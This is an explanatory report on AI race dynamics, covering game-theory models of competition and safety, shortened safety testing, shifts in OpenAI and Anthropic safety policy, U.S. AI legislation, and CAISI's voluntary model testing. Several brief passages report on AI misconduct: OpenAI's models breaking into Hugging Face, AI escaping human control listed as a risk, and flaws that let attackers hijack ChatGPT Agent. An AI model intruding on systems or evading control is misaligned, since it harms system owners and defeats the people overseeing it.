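When m is low, luck matters more and cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly. States are therefore less tempted to do it, and races are usually safer. A low m also weakens the finding about information. In one worked example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer on balance, because some states discover that their rival is too far away to worry about.

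A lead in AI hasn't been very decisive so far. Chinese companies kept competing despite GPT-4's 14-month lead. That could change if AI takes over most AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly.

A close race is the most dangerous kind in the 2013 model, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). If the two sides are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the side behind will gamble on an unsafe version of the technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China's developers are behind but capable, so a policy that holds them six or nine months back might make them take more risks than they would as equals, at least if hostility is high. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a risky technology safer can backfire, because competitors who were avoiding it may decide to use it.

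The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. The level of capability that is safe rises steadily, for example as alignment research advances. Whenever the leading company's capability is above that level, both companies face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and self-interest alone can make the companies wait for safety research to catch up. For risks in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

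Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its new models for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so breaking a tacit agreement to go slowly becomes more attractive. The earlier result seems to point the other way because teams in that game choose only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint, and news that the rival is close can only alarm them. When teams can keep responding, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, information also lets them check that the other side is still holding back. AI companies can respond to each other, and they use new models internally for weeks or months before announcing them, so the 2026 result is probably the better guide.

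Economists have also studied how the number of competitors affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, each company spends a larger share on speed as more companies join. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

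That would explain why AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why some might sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. Critics suspect they want protection from smaller competitors. The model shows that executives could be sincere, but not that any of them are.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three companies racing from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one common limit on research bound them all, set at the level best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the size of the effect under those assumptions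 and are not a forecast.

If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls much less. Safety audits, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, don't slow the race in Gan's model either, because each company still gains as much from speed. They can reduce the risk, though, by making companies put more effort into safety. Full openness does slow the race, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and companies would gain little by hurrying, but real companies publish late and withhold a lot.

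Competition can also delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that a company may wait to learn from a rival's experience at the rival's expense.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people behaved in a simulated race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them a step and a half forward and paid more immediately. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

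The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they didn't. The opponent's behavior mattered more. In the most detailed analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The game also put only the person who took a risk in danger, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

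### Does there have to be a race?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) agree that competition can make companies invest too little in safety. But they treat this as a collective action problem that companies can help solve, since all of them would be better off if they all showed restraint. They suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, sharing research on common problems, opening more AI work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

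In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the case for a race between states. The United States might race because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, a race also makes great-power war and loss of control over the AI more likely, and a state that puts survival first should want to avoid both.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and it races only because it fears the other will race. A prisoner's dilemma differs in that each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

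Much depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. In the 2013 model, a disaster costs a team only the prize it hoped to win. Suppose that a disaster instead has a payoff of −C. The rival then gives way if

s(1 − e) − (1 − s)C ≥ (s − D) − (1 − s + D)C

which simplifies to s ≤ D(1 + C)/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 when C = 0 to 0.8 when C = 1, and reaches complete safety when C = 1.5. As with enmity, the C in this condition is the rival's. American developers could afford to be more careful if their Chinese competitors were more afraid of a disaster, which is a selfish reason for wanting China to understand the risks.

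Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found something similar for two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to. In others, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake, which is what opponents of American restraint worry about. The 15% comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely. The model also covers only racing and stopping altogether, so it is a poor guide to whether a company should test a chatbot for another two weeks.

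A more basic objection is that one side may be racing an opponent that isn't racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled a 2026 book chapter on the AI race "The most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the chapter, warns that a real race would raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan turning into war.

A mistaken belief can start a race, because each side acts on what it thinks the other is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from the 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles. The U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

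Unlike those missiles, Chinese AI models can be downloaded and tested by anyone. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. So at least some Chinese companies are competing hard. It is much less clear whether China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and a company's plan doesn't settle that question.

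### Less time for testing

A developer that keeps its safety budget the same can still get less from it if AI development speeds up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

Companies have reportedly given testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026 testers complained to Axios about getting days instead of weeks, which suggests that the problem has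 continued.

These reports are the most direct evidence that competition reduces safety work, but the number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after Semafor's report, OpenAI said that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built automated tests to keep up and was still doing slower studies led by experts. A small update may well need less testing than a new model, and software can run some tests much faster than people can.

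Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was (Anthropic, 2026). The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If competition is the reason new models arrive so quickly, it weakens these tests even when developers don't cut them.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

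OpenAI's framework sets the safeguards that a dangerous model needs before release. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

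Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. If "more protective" means only more protective than the careless competitor, the minimum level of protection could be quite low. The clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other developers do, and separately lists the stricter ones that it thinks the whole industry needs but won't promise to take alone.

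Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admits that this has not happened yet. So Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected this situation, before competition had forced it to choose.

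Anthropic had other reasons too. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strictest protections may be impossible for one company alone. It cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that loosens a promise also has an interest in blaming its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

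The revision also made some requirements stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, have outside experts review it. It has also promised to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This promise makes Anthropic more careful if its competitors are careful. The people in the race experiment also took more care when their opponents did, but they took less care when their opponents were careless, as OpenAI's clause allows it to do.

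Competition can also raise safety standards. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic takes some credit for this. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in November 2026.

Accidents can push policy toward caution as well. In August 2026 OpenAI changed several safety practices and began rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did so partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

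### Companies or countries?

Very little of this evidence is about China. The competitors City AM named are all American. OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, so a careless release from either China or the United States could trigger it. Anthropic's argument about who would set the pace applies to developers anywhere.

In the 2013 model's terms, enmity is probably higher between the United States and China than between OpenAI and Google, because a government may fear losing a war, while a company that loses the race loses customers. But the leading American developers are about six months ahead of China's and, judging by how often they release new models, probably much closer than that to one another. A leading American developer therefore arguably has more reason to cut corners because of its American competitors than because of Chinese ones.

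A government can bind every company on its territory to the same rule, and in Gan's model a common rule removes most of the danger. No government can bind another country this way, so the United States and China would need an agreement and some way to check that both sides follow it.

Rivalry with China may therefore affect safety work mainly by discouraging the U.S. government from requiring it. When Anthropic explained its new policy, it complained that governments had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth and that safety had made little headway at the federal level. If fear of China keeps Congress from passing a common rule, American companies will keep competing with one another without one. This effect is harder to demonstrate than a cut in testing time, because it requires showing why particular bills failed.

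## How did the aim of beating China change U.S. safety law?

In 2023 the White House described safety testing as part of American leadership in AI, but by 2025 it called most safety rules an obstacle to that leadership. Officials usually justified the change by citing competition with China, or with unnamed "adversaries". The dates and wording of the documents suggest other causes too, including party politics and many companies' wish for a single national rule.

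### Biden's reporting rule

President Joe Biden issued the first federal rules for frontier models in October 2023. His *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), usually called Executive Order 14110, directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company building a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon, powering cyberattacks, or deceiving people to escape their control.

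A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of its own red-team tests. The reporting rule gave officials no power to block or delay a model.

Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had needed about a fifth of that number, so Biden was aiming at the next generation of models.

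Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents some powers over private industry for national defense. This made the rule quick both for him to create and for the next president to cancel.

Competition already mattered in 2023, when Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". But he counted safeguards as part of leadership, and he wanted to promote them with other nations, "including our competitors". Rivalry also gave him a reason to watch foreign developers, so he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for hacking. He did not treat rivalry as a reason to exempt American developers from safeguards.

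### The revocation, DeepSeek and Paris

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and did not replace the reporting rule. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it U.S. policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

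The new order's stated purpose was competition, although Trump did not name China in it. He also called for AI free from "ideological bias", a complaint about American companies and the previous administration. In their 2024 election platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked the order, so R1 can't be the reason for the repeal. The stock market did not react strongly until a week later. R1 made the argument about competition more persuasive, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. But a strong Chinese model can also be a reason for more testing, at least of Chinese models, and the administration soon drew that conclusion.

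Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other governments against buying technology from authoritarian regimes, a clear reference to China.

Much of the speech, however, was about Europe. Vance objected to European rules on online content and privacy that American companies found expensive. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

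### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, lists them.

Lutnick kept much of the technical work. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, develop guidelines, and work with other agencies on evaluations. Its new duties were to evaluate "adversary" AI systems and to secure American dominance of international standards.

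Some of the institute's broader concerns had been dropped before the word "safety" was removed from its name. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners. Wired also reported that NIST had dropped a request for tools to label AI-generated content and asked for work that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

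Lutnick's list of dangers is also narrower than Biden's. Biden gave three examples of what could make a model dangerous: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and escape from human control. Lutnick's examples cover only the first two. Because these are only examples, CAISI can still study loss of control, but it is no longer instructed to.

Competition was only part of Lutnick's explanation. He also complained that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised to free innovators from them. Many Republicans associated "AI safety" with policing speech, which helps explain why the institute's name changed more than its testing did. The administration kept the institute open, which suggests it did not believe that all government testing helped China.

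### The AI Action Plan

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on July 23, 2025. Beating rivals was the stated reason for nearly everything in it, including the parts about testing. Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new security vulnerabilities. According to the House Science Committee, the White House also recommended hiring leading AI researchers into government and preparing to respond to AI incidents. It made research on keeping AI under human control a priority, although Lutnick's list had omitted the danger of losing that control.

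Under the plan, CAISI would look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' systems, and Commerce would study how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. CAISI did both in its DeepSeek study, published two months later. The plan also called for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI projects that could affect national security.

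Two measures were not necessary for competing with China. On the same day, Trump set a political test for American models by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers could show neutrality by disclosing information such as their evaluations. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to AI risks.

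The plan did not require companies to submit models for testing. Concern about China had led to more government testing than Trump's first orders had, but only where companies agreed to it.

### The campaign against state laws

With no federal AI statute, states wrote their own. According to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Companies wanted Congress to override state law with federal law, which is called preemption.

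In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who championed the idea in the Senate, argued that the United States would beat China by innovating faster and would lose if it copied European regulation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

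Few of those 99 senators wanted China to win, but the China argument failed because they cared more about other things. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that state regulation was getting in the way. He created a task force at the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

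The order criticized Colorado's AI law by name. That law was about discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and it is hard to see how it would help a Chinese developer catch up with OpenAI. A draft leaked in November had also criticized California's frontier safety law, but the final version did not name it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their risk assessment of each new model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Within ten days of Trump's order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws survived because an executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic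 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" them.

Federal pressure worked better on a bill that had not yet passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill in 2026 to make large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved it unanimously, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Despite his support for AI rules, Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

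Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules like Colorado's. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such power.

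### What do state rules cost?

CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the cost of a frontier safety law.

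Those laws probably impose a small burden by comparison. SB 53 makes a large developer publish a safety plan, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written one before the law existed. A developer also has to prepare reports and is liable for false statements, which takes up some of its lawyers' time. But it doesn't have to wait for California's approval before releasing a model. The argument that oversight helps China depends on oversight delaying developers, and SB 53 delays them very little.

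Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, has a better case about state AI laws as a whole. At a debate in December 2026, he said that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information the sites can keep for that purpose. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that such conflicts are especially expensive for small businesses. However, California's law and Fiefia's bill put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of at least about $500 million.

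Fiefia replied that states act because Congress hasn't. When Trump revoked Biden's order, developers lost their only federal duty to report on the training of frontier models, and no statute has replaced it. States can fill part of this gap by making companies publish plans and report accidents, but they don't have the classified information that federal agencies use to test models for weapons risks. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But he criticized a provision in a proposed federal law that would override state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". He warned that new dangers could appear in that time and states might be unable to act on them.

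### Bills in Congress

Several bills would settle who tests frontier models and which state laws survive. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory federal testing program | No preemption | Sponsors asked Senate leaders for a vote in September |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI written into law, with voluntary testing | No section on state laws | Not enacted |
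| Great American AI Act | Broad federal rules for AI | Three-year freeze on rules for model development | Discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, incident reports and emergency federal orders | No new state duties in three areas | In House committees, with a rewrite under way |
| Senate talks led by Cruz and Klobuchar | Proof of reasonable precautions, possibly with government audits | Would block some state laws | Stalled in September |

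The strictest testing bill comes from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

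The bill has no pass mark, so a developer that took part in testing and supplied everything could release a model that did badly. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear how long a release might have to wait. The senators list economic competitiveness among the things AI puts at risk, alongside public safety, civil liberties and jobs. They treat foreign adversaries as people who might turn a model into a weapon, and never mention winning a race. A wider draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a testing program of the same name.

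Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed a much gentler approach. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. CAISI would assess models using public information or information companies volunteered, and would gain no new enforcement powers. The bill's stated aim is to maximize AI's benefits for everyone. It addresses rivalry by barring organizations controlled by certain foreign governments, including China's, from using CAISI's resources.

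Competition is most prominent in the bills that would override state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Its three-year freeze also drew written opposition from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states.

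In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, one part of a larger proposal. The Office of Rep. Obernolte said the bill's uniform standard and its focus on the largest developers were meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules and keep the United States "the global leader in AI". But the bill would also give the federal government more power than it has now. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that outside auditors, licensed by a new Commerce Department official, would examine companies' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty for a violation at $10 million a day and notes that the secretary would have to justify an order if the company challenged it.

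Obernolte and Trahan adopted Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did Hawley and Blumenthal, California, and Fiefia in Utah. Trump canceled the order that introduced the threshold, but lawmakers from both parties still use it to decide which developers are big enough to need rules.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would use "floor preemption", which lets a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one does. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Before the new Congress met on January 3, he hoped to pass a bill he had co-written in the summer, which would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*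 (2026) reported.

### Did fear of China stop the bills?

President Trump used the China argument in September 2026, when support for new rules was growing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. But China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The House left for its election recess without voting on the bills.

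Other Republicans denied that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead. He was working with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable care. By the end of the month their talks had stalled. In Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties and did not mention China.

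The president gave China as one reason for his opposition, which would have made any bill hard to pass. But some of the delay came from disputes that would exist without a foreign rival, such as how much power to leave to the states. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so they will need Republican votes. Cruz has said he hopes the two parties can agree next year on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

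## Why are government and industry said to need each other, and what has their testing found?

Congress has not made testing compulsory, so the U.S. government usually needs a developer's consent to examine an American model before release. CAISI has obtained that consent through voluntary agreements since 2024. Supporters of these agreements argue that companies and the government each have something the other lacks. Results published in 2025 support part of this argument, because government testers found serious weaknesses that the companies had missed. The arrangement came under strain in 2026, when the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, one of CAISI's two oldest partners.

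### What each side brings

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for government and industry to work more closely together to win the technology competition with China. Congress had created the commission, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. CAISI and the companies it tests now make a more specific argument for working together on frontier models.

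Government and industry are said to need each other partly because companies have the models and most of the people who understand them. Companies certainly have the models, since CAISI can't test an unreleased American one without permission. The claim about people is weaker, because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already employ people who can find flaws that a developer's own staff overlooked. Still, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, recommends quicker hiring, competitive pay and temporary government jobs for industry researchers, which suggests that CAISI has trouble recruiting.

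According to OpenAI, no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and hacking, secure computers or links with allied governments. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* likewise says that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments".

The case for government and industry working together is most convincing for nuclear weapons, because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret that a company can't easily tell whether a model's answer gives away something dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, and government laboratories to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones. According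 to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing, and the company now runs it on real conversations with Claude. The 96% figure doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms, which matters because most people who ask about nuclear physics are students or engineers. Secrets probably matter less in hacking, since private security firms also employ many experts.

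Supporters also say that trusted products sell better. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to use it. His *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for "lasting American leadership". There isn't much evidence that trust increases sales. DeepSeek's models spread quickly in 2025 even though they were far easier to hijack than American ones, so many users evidently didn't know or didn't mind.

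A foreign bank or ministry may be more careful than someone who downloads a free model. But test results can reassure it only if it can read them, and approval from American security agencies might not reassure a foreign government.

A better reason for testing is that the government needs to know how strong its own country's models are. Public estimates of the American lead cover only released models. A government that can test unreleased ones can measure the lead more accurately, even if its testers never find a flaw. That should appeal both to officials who want to speed up AI development and to those who want to slow it down.

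Tests tied to a release can still come too late for this purpose, so OpenAI also wants outside assessors to check regularly on models inside companies, especially on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors.

### How the agreements work

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed on terms for giving it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer.

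The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST didn't say which terms had changed. On May 5, 2026, it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing, which brought CAISI's partners to five.

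A test begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and members of the TRAINS Taskforce regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, where testers can use secret information about a weapon or a foreign hacking group without exposing it. The developer then decides what to change, and CAISI may keep testing the model after release.

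By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. That is about two a month since the first agreements, close to the rate at which leading developers release frontier models. But CAISI may have evaluated some models several times and others not at all, so the rate doesn't show that it tested every release.

Microsoft and NIST also plan to develop shared data sets and methods for finding out how AI systems behave when people misuse them and what unexpected things they do. Microsoft compares this to stress-testing airbags, seatbelts and brakes.

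The agreements don't give CAISI the power over AI models that the federal government has over cars. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Garance Burke notes that federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. CAISI can't stop or delay a release, or make a company fix what it finds. NIST calls the resulting improvements "voluntary", and its announcements mention neither a pass mark nor a duty to publish results. The release review under Executive Order 14409 is a separate scheme.

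OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most experience of voluntary testing, have both asked for a stronger system. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

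Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's plan, calls this "a sharply different answer". Under OpenAI's plan, the public would learn that a company had ignored a warning, perhaps after the damage was done, while Anthropic's could let a mistaken or politically motivated official hold up a safe product.

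### What the testers found

The best evidence that joint testing works comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025.

OpenAI asked CAISI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

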